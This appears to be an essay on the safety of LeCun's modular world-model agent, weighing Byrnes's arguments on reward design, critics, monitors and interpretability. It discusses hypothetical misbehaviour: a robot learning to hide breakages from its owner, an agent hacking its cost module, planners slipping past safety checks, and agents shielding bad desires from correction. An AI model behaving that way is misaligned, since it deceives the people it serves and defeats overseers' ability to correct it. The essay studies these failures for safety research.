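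But a lot of useful work requires little invention. A robot that loads dishwashers can do well with variations on what people have shown it, and chemical plant operators usually want to keep the plant within known conditions. In Ni and colleagues' experiments, strong penalties significantly lowered scores on six of eight low-quality datasets but made little difference where the recordings included expert behaviour. On one medium-quality dataset, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. Pessimism seems to do little harm when the recordings already contain good solutions. Byrnes's objection is strong for the AI scientists he has in mind, but much weaker for most household and factory robots.

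However, a penalty on unusual actions wouldn't stop a robot from repeating a habit that has become dangerous, such as putting knives in a low drawer after a toddler arrives. When an AI scientist emails a design for a new solar cell, the action is familiar but its consequences are not. A penalty on unfamiliar consequences would block the email. A penalty on unfamiliar actions would let it through, but would also let through an email containing a dangerous design, so someone would still have to check the design itself.

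## The brain as a model: innate rewards and a learned value function

LeCun and Byrnes both point to animals as agents whose fixed drives train a learned evaluator. Animals react to pain, hunger and sweetness from birth, and they learn what to expect from almost everything else. In his 2022 paper, LeCun suggests that the intrinsic cost in his design might correspond to reward structures in the mammalian basal ganglia, including the amygdala, and the critic to a part of the prefrontal cortex that predicts reward. Byrnes has worked out the comparison in much more detail, and he concludes that an agent can become more dangerous as its critic gets better at predicting the hardwired reward.

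### A part that learns and a part that steers

Byrnes studies "brain-like AGI", meaning future artificial general intelligence that uses the same algorithmic tricks as the human brain. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he says he expects a large shift in AI research towards such systems. He considers LeCun's design similar enough to brain-like AGI for the same safety arguments to apply.

In *Two subsystems*, part of an introductory series that he revised in January 2026, Byrnes divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. He argues that the Learning Subsystem, more than 90% of the human brain by volume, learns from scratch, meaning that its outputs are random and useless at first and become useful through experience. It includes the cortex, the hippocampus, the cerebellum, the amygdala and most of the basal ganglia. The Steering Subsystem is the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and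 brainstem, and the genome specifies its circuits.

On this account, LeCun has put his hardwired cost in a part of the brain that learns. That matters little for a robot, since the two men agree on the arrangement itself:

| LeCun's agent | Byrnes's account of the brain |
|---|---|
| Intrinsic cost | Innate drives in the hypothalamus and brainstem |
| Critic | A value function trained by those drives |
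| Encoder and world model | A predictive model that the cortex learns from the senses |
| Planner | A process that proposes thoughts and keeps the ones with a high value |

Some steering circuits act on the body directly, such as by causing goosebumps in the cold. Others send rewards to the part of the brain that learns. Byrnes thinks differences in these rewards largely explain why squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to seek status, although their cortexes are broadly similar.

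The Steering Subsystem also has its own sensory processing. Visual signals go to the visual cortex, which learns, and to the superior colliculus in the brainstem, which in Byrnes's account does not. He explains the duplication with the example of a mouse that runs away when a dark blob expands above it, since the blob is often a bird. The genome can't connect the escape reaction to the visual cortex, because nobody can know in advance which of its neurons, if any, will come to represent expanding blobs. So the mouse needs a second, cruder detector that works from birth.

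An engineer who writes a guardrail over latent vectors faces the same difficulty as the mouse's genome. Byrnes writes that he would "absolutely" give an AI two sensory systems, whereas LeCun's agent has only its learned encoder. A fixed second system would protect some guardrails from changes in the encoder, but only those that can work from crude cues. The brainstem can't detect anything as abstract as debt or soy sauce, so a brain has to use its crude detectors to train a more sophisticated one.

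### From a first taste to a plan

Suppose a four-year-old tastes fudge for the first time. Signals from the tongue reach both subsystems. The innate circuits respond to the sugar and fat with salivation and a reward, say 8. The child's value function had predicted 2, an error of 6. If each experience corrects half of the error, the prediction is 5 for the next piece and 6.5 for the one after that, and later predictions approach 8.

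The correction applies to whatever was active in the child's world model at the time. That should be the idea of eating fudge, but it could be the red tin or the kitchen table. Byrnes calls this step credit assignment. In *The technical alignment problem*, from the same series, he gives an example of it failing. If Tessa punches him in the stomach and he mistakes her for her identical twin, Jessa, he will become nervous around Jessa. He describes human superstitions as failures of this kind.

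A week later, the child has no sugar on her tongue, so her taste circuits have nothing to respond to. But when she thinks of fudge, her value function rates the thought at 1. Remembering that her grandmother keeps a tin of it raises the rating to 2, and planning to ask for some after lunch raises it to 4. Her brain tends to keep the highest-rated thoughts, so an idle memory turns into a plan, even though her innate circuits never contained the ideas of a grandmother, a tin or lunch.

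If someone tells her that the tin is empty, her world model changes and she drops the plan, but she still likes fudge. If a piece makes her sick, her liking for fudge changes too. Byrnes treats these as two separate learning processes, where one updates the world model and the other adjusts what the person wants.

Wants can also conflict. Byrnes describes someone who feels nauseous while ordering a cake for next week. The thought of eating triggers innate disgust, although the person knows the nausea will have passed by then. They may still order the cake because its learned value is high enough, or because they like to think of themselves as sensible and far-sighted. The second motive is social, and it becomes important later in his argument.

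### How much of this is neuroscience

Researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control aggression, parenting and sociability, as Byrnes notes in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*. He expects the same is true of humans. Even fruit flies send smell signals to two separate regions, one of which learns.

The claim that the whole cortex learns from scratch is a hypothesis. Byrnes lists the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly among its likely supporters. Byrnes expects strong disagreement from evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who think people are born with specialised cognitive modules. Other researchers think evolution gave the cortex something like the pretraining of a neural network. If either group is right, part of what makes people kind may be innate knowledge in the cortex, and engineers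 who copied only the drives would leave it out.

Byrnes goes further and argues that all human desires, including the desire for justice, ultimately come from the Steering Subsystem. One of his arguments is that if programmers set the reward of the game-playing agent MuZero to zero forever, it would act at random and never start fighting for justice. This shows that reinforcement learning needs a reward, but not that the brain has no other source of motives. His account of the circuits behind compassion is even more speculative, and he says he is hypothesising the cell groups involved.

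Byrnes trained as a physicist, but people who study the brain take him seriously. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* calls his work "a remarkable synthesis", and its author had proposed in 2016 that evolution built many specific cost functions into the brain. Byrnes's synthesis may still need testing, even if it fits the existing evidence well.

### Outer and inner alignment

Byrnes uses the comparison to define two ways an agent's motives can go wrong. An agent is outer-aligned if its hardwired reward is high when the agent does what its designers intended and low when it doesn't. It is inner-aligned if its value function rates each plan according to the reward the plan would actually bring. In LeCun's terms, outer alignment means that the intrinsic cost matches the designers' wishes, and inner alignment means that the critic matches the intrinsic cost.

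The robot that drugs its patients to make them happy is outer-misaligned, and the CoinRun critic that valued the end wall more than the coin was inner-misaligned. Both terms come from the 2019 paper *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which applied them to cases where an outer training process, like evolution, produces a system with its own goals. Byrnes instead uses them for what happens within one agent's lifetime.

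The division fits LeCun's agent less neatly because the cost is computed from an encoder's output. Suppose a correct rule about blades returns 0 because the encoder failed to detect a person behind the table. If the critic accurately forecasts that 0, the agent is inner-aligned. The fault is therefore an outer one by Byrnes's definition, since the cost fails to reflect what the designers wanted, even though the formula they wrote is correct.

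Inner alignment also isn't always desirable. An agent might consider a plan to hack into its cost module and make it report the lowest possible cost. A critic that forecast the module's future output perfectly would rate this plan very highly, so the agent would want to carry it out. If the critic rated the plan badly, it would be inaccurate, and so inner-misaligned by definition. Byrnes calls this a Catch-22. He proposes judging each change to the value function by whether it brings the agent closer to the designers' intentions, rather than by whether it makes the forecasts more accurate.

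### A critic that predicts too well

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes applies the same reasoning to training as a whole. He describes learning as a process that "sculpts" an agent's desires to match its reward more and more closely. If the reward is flawed, desires that match it closely enough will have the same flaws.

Suppose a household robot has broken a vase. Its hardwired cost rises when its owner looks annoyed, which the designers hoped would discourage both breakages and lies. If the owner finds hidden pieces, their annoyance raises the cost by 6, but they find them only one time in six, so hiding the pieces adds 1 on average. Any annoyance comes after the planned steps, so only the critic's prediction of future cost can distinguish hiding the pieces from admitting the breakage.

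| Plan | Cost the designers would want | Average hardwired cost | Critic after a month | Critic after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the owner | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Hide the pieces | 10 | 1 | 6 | 1 |

In the first month, the robot hid two breakages and the owner discovered both. The critic therefore overestimated the cost of hiding things by 5, so the robot told the owner about the vase. After a year, the critic's forecasts were exactly right, and the robot hid the pieces instead.

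Too little sculpting causes the opposite problem. Byrnes suggests thinking of goal misgeneralization as what happens when nobody updates an agent's desires, and of reward exploitation as what happens when updates make them worse. But "too little" can't just mean too short a time, because more of the same training would not have taught the CoinRun agent to value the coin.

Byrnes considers stopping the robot's critic from training after the first month too crude a remedy, because it works only if the agent learns the intended goal before the flawed one. For honesty, he is fairly sure the agent would learn the flawed goal first. People get annoyed when they catch a lie, so "don't get caught" is closer to what the agent experiences than "don't mislead anyone". The robot in the example was honest after a month only because its owner happened to find both of the things it hid.

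Byrnes is more interested in preventing some updates while allowing others. For example, engineers might locate a concept such as "human flourishing" in the agent's world model, give it a very high value by hand, and stop later training from eroding it. An agent can also limit its own updates by avoiding certain experiences. Byrnes has never smoked, for example, because he doesn't want to start craving cigarettes. An agent with bad desires could use the same foresight to avoid experiences that would correct them. Software may also be able to change its own learning rate, which is far easier than changing a human brain through surgery.

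A learned value function can override the innate reward. In *Reward Function Design*, from December 2025, Byrnes gives the example of a highly addictive drug, which the innate reward would rate as good but many people's learned value function rates as bad. In those people, "the value function wins". Some people with an addiction also change the reward itself by taking naltrexone, which in effect makes their reward function agree with their values.

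LeCun's agent might take the drug even if its critic predicts harmful consequences. In Byrnes's account, people judge far-sighted plans mainly by their learned value function, whereas LeCun's planner adds the critic's forecast to the intrinsic costs of all the predicted states. Suppose the drug has an intrinsic cost of −20 during the planned steps and the critic adds 8 for the consequences. The total is −12, which is lower than the cost of 0 for refusing, so the agent takes the drug. An agent that used only its critic's forecast would refuse. A critic that departs from a flawed hardwired cost can therefore protect LeCun's agent only when the flaw takes effect after the planned steps, or when the cost the critic adds is large enough to outweigh the flaw.

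Leaving desires partly unsculpted is also risky, because the result depends on what the agent happened to learn first and is therefore hard to predict. Byrnes considers this a minor problem compared with what happens to a concept when the world changes. Suppose engineers have installed "human flourishing" as a goal, and the agent considers talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith. The plan fits some of the concept's associations and conflicts with others. A person would think it over and keep consulting their social instincts. The agent has no such instincts, so its verdict might be close to random.

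A commenter replied that Claude can already reason in detail about somewhat unfamiliar moral cases, using intuitions from its training. Byrnes, who had anticipated this objection, thinks such cases are more familiar to a language model than they look, because of science fiction and people's reactions to it. Whoever is right about Claude, the worry is greater for a household robot, because its critic has learned from a few kitchens rather than from most of what people have written.

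Another commenter suggested treating the reward as evidence about what is valuable instead of as the value itself. An agent unsure whether the owner's calm meant the robot was being honest would have a reason to avoid actions it couldn't undo. That seems sensible, but somebody would have to tell the agent how reliable the evidence was in different situations.

### Rewards that respond to thoughts

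The vase example depends on a reward that can penalise only lies that are discovered. Byrnes calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on visible actions and the state of the world. A reward for winning at chess is behaviourist, as are nearly all rewards in reinforcement learning research. A non-behaviourist reward also depends on what the agent is thinking. Curiosity is non-behaviourist because it depends on the agent's own predictions, although Byrnes thinks it makes safety worse. He adds that an agent may need innate curiosity only early in training, because a knowledgeable agent will look for information whenever it is useful.

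Byrnes illustrates the difference with a supernatural being, Omega, who offers him a series of increasingly immoral bargains. By the tenth day, Omega is offering his spouse a small bubble tea if he presses a button that vaporises a planet of billions of happy aliens, too far away for anyone ever to find out. An agent with a behaviourist reward could learn to accept after gaining from many smaller violations that nobody noticed. Byrnes refuses because he knows the aliens would suffer, and thinking about their suffering is itself unpleasant.

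His proposed mechanism starts with crude innate detectors for faces, voices and touch. When they detect a person, a predictor learns which patterns in the brain's thoughts go with the presence of people. When nobody is there, the predictor stops learning but keeps making predictions, so thinking about an absent friend can set off the same reaction as seeing that friend. People therefore don't learn from a friend's absence that the friend's suffering no longer matters.

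In a simpler example from Byrnes, seeing a large spider has a cost of 5. If the cost depended only on vision, closing one's eyes would reduce it to 0, and a person would learn that this solves the problem. But if a predictor has learned to react to the idea of a nearby spider, the cost stays high with the eyes closed. In *Reward Function Design*, he calls this "generalization upstream of the reward signals", because the learning happens before the reward and not only in the value function the reward trains.

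This would be useful to a robot that has just seen someone kneel behind a table. But such a predictor can keep confirming itself. In a person with a phobia, just the idea of a spider produces the fear, and nothing in the brain registers that garden spiders are harmless, so thousands of encounters may not correct the error. If designers used this mechanism for a guardrail, the resulting rule would be hard to unlearn, whether or not it was right.

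LeCun's agent has part of what Byrnes asks for, because its planner scores imagined states. If the world model predicts that a plan will hurt someone in the next room, the intrinsic cost module can penalise that plan even if the robot will never see the injury. But the module would have to recognise pain in a latent prediction about someone out of sight, and training on labelled video of people in view might not teach it to do that. The module also scores predicted situations, not intentions, so it does not penalise a plan to deceive the owner unless the deception appears in one of those situations.

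Byrnes's main example of a reward for thoughts is Approval Reward. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, also from December 2025, he argues that people feel good when someone they are paying attention to is pleased with them, or when they merely imagine that person's approval. Someone saving for three months to buy a car can feel proud on the first day because they imagine what their friends would think, so they are not only accepting discomfort now for pleasure later. Byrnes believes this may happen thousands of times a day, and that it explains why people follow norms when nobody is watching.

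LeCun's list of drives includes praise from humans, but this is praise the agent observes. If a programmer secretly pressed a reward button whenever a robot followed a rule, Byrnes would expect the robot to want people to notice it following rules, but not to take pride in following them. He names LeCun among the researchers who expect advanced AI to come from agents of this broad type. He argues that such agents will have no Approval Reward unless programmers deliberately write one, and nobody yet knows how to do that.

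Rewards for thoughts also make outer and inner alignment harder to distinguish. Byrnes defines outer misalignment as rewarding behaviour the programmer didn't want. But if an agent feels something like guilt while it is only considering a lie, there is no behaviour yet for the programmer to approve or reject.

Since then, he has concentrated on how to write better rewards. His January 2026 revision added "reward function design" to the research programmes he recommends, giving it four stars out of five for priority. He complains that researchers have put far more effort into maximising rewards than into designing them, and have produced only a few interesting ideas, such as curiosity and reward shaping. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, from February, had already made the argument of his July essay, that planning and reinforcement learning produce ruthless AI by default. In June,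 Byrnes (2026) repeated in *Sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate* that he strongly expects superintelligent AI to be ruthless unless someone makes a breakthrough in alignment.

The warning is hard to dismiss, because a planner that minimises a flawed cost will keep lowering that cost as far as it can. The proposed cure is much less well supported. Byrnes says he hasn't worked out every detail of Approval Reward in humans, and no working agent has anything like it.

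### What people are evidence for

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, starts from the observation that people don't usually pursue their own reward signals. It holds that reward shapes an agent's values rather than being what the agent values. A reward strengthens the considerations that led to the action before it. The child in the fudge example may come to care about fudge, about visiting her grandmother and about her grandmother herself. Each of these concerns is a "shard", which influences her decisions in situations like those where it formed. None of them has to refer to reward, and a girl who loves her grandmother has a reason to refuse a drug that would make her stop caring.

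If this is right, it is normal for values to depart from the reward, as they do in every human being, and designers who try to make a critic match its reward exactly have the wrong goal. Byrnes agrees with much of this. His non-smoker behaves as shard theory would predict, and he cites a proposal by Turner in which an AI acquires good values early and then protects them from further training. But he emphasises that the learning algorithm keeps pulling the value function towards the reward. He also lists shard theory among the explanations of human decency that he finds "wrong, handwavy, or otherwise unsatisfying", and prefers to credit Approval Reward.

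Shard theory offers little reassurance about LeCun's planner, though. The planner can look for actions that lead to a low intrinsic cost even if the agent has never learned to value that outcome, just as it can plan to cover a smoke detector without having done so before.

A broader argument for optimism is that most people are reasonably kind. If Byrnes is right about the brain, people are also agents with hardwired rewards and learned values, so such agents can be kind. Byrnes made this argument on the podcast *Doom Debates*, saying he thinks there is an answer because the brain uses reinforcement learning and planning without producing a ruthless agent. In the same interview, he put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 90%. These views are compatible because people show only that some reward function works, and engineers don't know which one.

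People are also a weaker example than they may seem. High-functioning sociopaths are intelligent but appear to lack some of the usual social instincts, so intelligence doesn't automatically bring kindness. A reader of Byrnes's essay on sculpting added that for most of history almost nobody objected to slavery, even among people who saw slaves suffer every day. People also have little ability to rewrite their own drives or copy themselves, so their good behaviour is weaker evidence about an agent that could do both.

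The same reader drew a more hopeful conclusion from this history. If compassion has grown so much in a few centuries, innate drives can't account for most of it, because they have hardly changed. The reader argues that people absorb moral ideas from their culture into their world models, reason about them, and gradually come to feel them, as with utilitarian concern for distant strangers. This resembles LeCun's view that culture and norms act through the critic. It also suggests that a good upbringing might make up for an incomplete list of hardwired drives.

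Byrnes doubts that an upbringing would transfer so easily, because an AI would not grow up with a human body, at human speed, in a human society. He also expects the effects of an upbringing to fade. Parents can often shape a child's behaviour at home, but children who move to a distant city frequently find that other habits suit them better. For a brain-like AI that keeps learning, he recommends assuming by default that its "childhood" in the lab will hardly matter in the long run.

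The arithmetic of a simple critic supports his view. If each new experience replaces 1% of an old forecast, less than 1% of the original remains after 500 experiences that contradict it. Larger networks can retain old preferences longer, and Brown and Young's maze agents still preferred features from their first stage of training after a second stage. An agent could also protect what it learned early on by avoiding experiences that would change it, as Byrnes does by avoiding cigarettes. But a household robot can't choose its owner. If its developers taught it in a test home to admit every breakage, it could unlearn that in a home where nobody checks for breakages.

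## Whether separate modules make the errors easier to find and correct

Engineers could notice that the household robot was becoming less honest before it hid anything. Once a month, they could show its critic a broken vase and compare the predicted costs of telling the owner and hiding the pieces. If hiding them had the lower predicted cost, the engineers would know that the robot was likely to do so next time. They can run this test because they know which network is the critic and what its output means.

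In the comments on his essay about LeCun's paper, Byrnes says a big difference between such agents and language models is that engineers know where the agent's world model and critic each sit in memory, what each does and how training updates it, even though each may be "a big mess of a trillion uninterpretable floating-point numbers". If a single network that turns camera images into movements learns the wrong goal, no separate part contains that goal for engineers to replace. Being able to locate and replace the critic is probably the best argument left for LeCun's design, because it holds even if the critic is wrong.

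### Testing and editing a critic

In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) ran tests much like the one with the vase. Their agent played Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. It earned 1 point for each of 22 achievements and gained or lost 0.1 with each unit of health. The researchers changed only one detail of a game state and compared the critic's estimates before and after the change.

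The critic had learned many of the game's rules. For example, the agent can mine a diamond only with an iron pickaxe, and in 95.6% of 3,483 states the critic's estimate was highest when both the diamond and the pickaxe were present. The critic had also learned a cruder rule, which was to lower its estimate as the agent's inventory filled, because fewer rewards are left once the agent has collected more. This rule interfered with some tests. The critic typically gave a lower estimate when the agent had the wooden pickaxe it needed to mine nearby stone, so that test can't show whether the critic had learned what the pickaxe is for.

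The study also found a fault in the reward. The agent ended 69% of 10,000 games by walking into lava, usually when its food, water or energy had nearly run out. It loses 0.1 reward for each unit of health lost to starvation, but there was no penalty for ending the game in lava. In 72% of the states just before the agent entered the lava, the critic's estimate was negative, meaning that it predicted a net loss from playing on. When Naderi and colleagues trained a new agent with a penalty of 2 for dying, the behaviour stopped. Examining the critic helped explain the problem, but they fixed it by changing the hardwired reward, which was easy because the game's software detects a death.

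LeCun's critic would be harder to test because its input is a latent vector instead of a list of named items like Crafter's states. Engineers would have to change the scene or the camera image and encode it again. They could also choose a type of critic that is easier to analyse. *SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2025) uses one that lets software calculate how much each part of the state contributed to an estimate. But with a latent vector, the result might be that coordinate 212 contributed most, which helps only if someone knows what that coordinate represents.

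Byrnes suggests in a footnote to his essay that engineers who understood the critic well enough could use it for more than diagnosis, by connecting their intentions directly to the agent's motivations. The intrinsic cost then wouldn't have to be perfect. In the vase example, an accurate critic forecasts a cost of 1 for hiding the pieces and 3 for telling the owner. Engineers who found this could raise the forecast for hiding to 10, the cost they want it to have.

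Training the critic on old memories that record a low cost for hiding things might gradually undo the edit. The engineers would also have to correct the costs in those memories or protect the forecast from further training.

### Tracing a fault to one module

*LePlanner* (Bansal, Naphade and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair that separate modules made easier. The researchers kept the encoder and world model frozen and trained a network to produce plans, replacing the usual search. In a block-pushing task, the network succeeded in 88% of 50 test episodes when it carried out each five-part plan to the end, but in only 52% when it replanned after every part. More frequent replanning should not hurt, so the researchers suspected a bug. They ruled out six explanations, including errors in the world model.

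The cause was the planner's training objective, which scored only the distance to the goal at the end of the plan. Reaching a nearby goal immediately scored the same as reaching it at the last moment. The planner had learned to arrive late, and every replan pushed back the end of the plan. Bansal and colleagues changed the objective to reward arriving on time, and success with constant replanning rose to 94%. They found and corrected the misspecified objective without changing the encoder or the world model.

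*Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) found the fault in the encoder. Probes, small models trained to read a particular fact from a latent vector, could not locate the objects or the tool that pushed them. The researchers repaired the encoder by also training it to predict which action led from one vector to the next.

An encoder is much harder to repair than a planner, because engineers who change it also have to refit everything that uses its vectors. The critic is easier to replace because the planner uses only its forecast. However, the fast policy may still reproduce behaviour learned from plans that the old critic rated highly.

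Byrnes doubts that this kind of debugging will work for very capable agents. In *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI*, he argues that programmers of game-playing agents patch one exploit after another instead of giving the agents good intentions. This works because the agents can do no real harm and the programmers can always respond to the latest exploit. An agent that makes creative plans in the real world might anticipate the patch. He adds that researchers have been able to experiment on agents with callous objectives for decades and still haven't solved the problem.

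This objection has little force for a robot that pushes blocks, because its makers can still correct it after it acts, but it is more serious for an AI scientist. Even for simple robots, separate modules mainly help engineers find where a correction is needed. The engineers still have to work out what the correction should be. Nobody has a formula for honesty comparable to the penalty for dying in Crafter.

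### Reading a plan before the robot carries it out

Ivan Vendrov argues in *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* that the design makes an agent much easier to interpret, because the agent plans explicitly with a model that only predicts. If people can understand the predicted states, they can check them before the agent acts and reject any plan that includes a catastrophe. He acknowledges that a powerful enough agent could learn to evade these checks, but thinks the design gives the people checking it a big advantage. One commenter preferred to say that interpretability seems extraordinarily hard in this approach and would be even harder in others.

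A JEPA has no decoder to turn its predictions into pictures, which makes them hard to inspect. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) attributes this difficulty to the structure of the design. But researchers can train a decoder afterwards without changing the model, as *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) does for V-JEPA 2. That paper also shows the subgoals that a high-level planner chose in a maze, so people can sometimes interpret subgoals that have no names.

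A decoded picture may be wrong because the world model made a bad prediction or because the decoder rendered a good one badly. To tell which, Bansal and colleagues also encode and decode the real image. If that picture matches the original and the decoded prediction doesn't, the error is in the world model. In a task with two rooms, their decoder was almost exact. It showed that the world model had predicted the agent would be stuck against a wall, while the real agent went through the doorway. Their block-pushing decoder was blurrier, so they relied on it for the positions of objects but not for fine detail.

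Missing objects are a bigger concern for safety. *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026) reports that when LeWAM's predictions were decoded, objects irrelevant to the task were almost completely missing in one task and missing or misplaced in another. It suggests that the decoder invented the misplaced ones. If a decoded plan shows nobody behind the table, an engineer can't tell whether the space is empty or the model has left someone out.

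A robot that replans ten times a second makes 36,000 plans an hour, which is too many for people to review, so software would have to do most of the checking. Roman Leventov suggested in the comments on Byrnes's essay that separate networks could translate predicted states into text, so people might not need to understand the world model's inner workings.

The planner could exploit mistakes in these networks too. Suppose a check has an independent 2% chance of missing each harmful plan, and the planner submits its next-best plan after each rejection. If its 50 best plans are all harmful, there is a 64% chance that one of them passes. If the robot instead stops and calls a person after three rejections, the chance is about 6%. *UniJEPA* (2026) suggests another reason to stop. When its planning fails, the predicted path typically diverges where the scene becomes ambiguous, for example because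 something is hidden.

Acting on a world model's predictions can also distort what it learns. In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, Byrnes imagines people who secretly read a model's stock forecasts and buy whenever it predicts that a price will rise. Their purchases help push the price up, but they don't act on predicted falls, so the model gradually stops predicting falls.

A safety monitor could have a similar effect. Suppose it stops the robot's arm whenever the world model predicts that a blade will come close to someone. If the training log records the planned movement but not the monitor's intervention, every such prediction looks wrong, and the model learns to stop making them. Byrnes proposes telling the model what people have read from it, so the log should include both the prediction and the stop.

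### Leventov's altruism module

In *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, Leventov proposes an Altruism Controller that monitors for plans driven by non-social costs. It keeps statistics on how much the agent's plans are influenced by social cost terms, such as people's happiness, and by instrumental ones, such as power and resources.

The normal balance between instrumental and social terms depends on the situation and the level of planning. Instrumental terms would usually dominate the fine movements of opening a kitchen cabinet, but a plan for the whole day should mainly serve people, unless the robot is alone on a space probe. If instrumental terms dominate a plan where they normally don't, the agent reconsiders, or the configurator adjusts the planner to try to make its plans more social.

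Suppose instrumental terms normally account for 20% of the benefit of a day's plan. A plan to spend the day guarding the charging dock might get 90% of its benefit from them, which would trigger the controller. Byrnes's robot that drugs its patients would probably not trigger it, because nearly all the plan's benefit would count as social under the robot's own rubric. The controller can detect when selfish drives dominate a plan, but not when a social drive is misspecified.

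The proposal assumes that the robot's past plans are a good standard. The critic would also have to forecast social and instrumental costs separately, since nobody can recover the two from a single total.

Leventov accepts that the robot could tamper with the controller. He also proposes critics that judge whether a plan shows a human-like grasp of fields such as ethics, physics and psychology, though he thinks this approach depends on an enormous amount of new science. Byrnes's objection that he wouldn't know what code to write applies even if only one person's opinion matters. A simple controller without these critics looks more practical because it would need little more than bookkeeping, and it might catch some of the battery-driven scheming that Byrnes worries about.

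### Whether the modules keep their roles

Inspecting a module by its role is useful only if the module does what its name suggests. Vendrov warns that, depending on how engineers train the agent, the world model or the configurator might learn an implicit policy. For example, a world model that always predicted an accident on the stairs would in effect keep the robot downstairs, regardless of the critic's forecast. Although LeCun's paper doesn't say that all the modules train together, Vendrov expects them to adapt to one another because training signals from the cost can reach the world model and the configurator has to learn how to adjust the other modules.

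Byrnes is "moderately optimistic" that a world model can remain just a world model, mainly because it would train only on prediction errors. In most such training, the model predicts data that already exist, such as the next frame of a recorded video. Manipulating the world can't make these predictions more accurate, so training doesn't reward manipulation. The usual training method also adjusts the model only through the calculations its designers intended. If the model happened to find a way to corrupt its own training signal, training would be as likely to remove that behavior as to keep it.

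These reasons apply only partly to LeCun's agent. If the gradient from training the cost reaches the world model, the model no longer trains on prediction alone. Stopping that gradient would therefore help here as well as against under-reporting. Byrnes also had in mind a world model with a more transparent structure than a deep network. He asks who knows what a 200-layer network is calculating in layer 100, and LeCun's modules are deep networks.

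The critic's role may be harder to keep separate. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a critic "a learned measuring instrument", not a second agent. But a commenter on Byrnes's essay argued that a critic may well learn to plan. For example, to forecast whether a knife will still be in the drawer tomorrow, the critic has to predict whether the robot will move it. The commenter recommended ignoring the labels and looking at how engineers build and train each part. Byrnes considers a planner hidden inside the world model unlikely, and worries more about an agent whose modules all work as intended but together produce a harmful plan.

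In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found a hidden planner in a model-free network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back. They trained probes on the network's activity for each square to predict where the agent would later walk and push boxes. The predicted moves formed connected routes, which the network extended from the boxes and the targets and revised when a route was blocked.

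They then edited the plan by altering the activity to make the agent take a longer route than usual in specially designed levels. Edits to the last layer worked 98.8% of the time for walking routes and 80.6% for pushing a box, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for edits in random directions.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found the plans in 59 of a similar network's 96 internal channels, without needing probes. Changing the channels for box and agent movements redirected the agent's next action in 88% of tests. The same channels also seem to evaluate routes, but they don't measure a route's length, even though the reward penalized each step by 0.1 in training. The agent prefers short routes only because its search usually completes them first. The network's value output probably just counts the active squares in these channels, so the critic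 appears to depend on the plan it is supposed to evaluate.

Taufeeque and colleagues call this network a mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal search. Their finding supports the worry about blurred roles, but it also weakens the claim that a single network's goals can't be located, since they found much of the planning process and could change its result. Their case was unusually easy, though, because the network is small and its channels are laid out like the game board, while a latent vector describing a kitchen has no such layout.

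LeCun's agent has a built-in planner, whereas a Sokoban network has to develop its own to do well. One reader of Vendrov's post argued that the built-in planner leaves less pressure for a second one to emerge, and another replied that every module still has to optimise something to do its job. The first argument is reasonable for the world model but weak for Mode-1's fast policy, which has to choose good actions without calling the planner. Engineers could test the policy the way Bush and colleagues tested their Sokoban network, by checking whether its internal activity predicts moves many steps ahead and whether editing that activity changes the robot's route.
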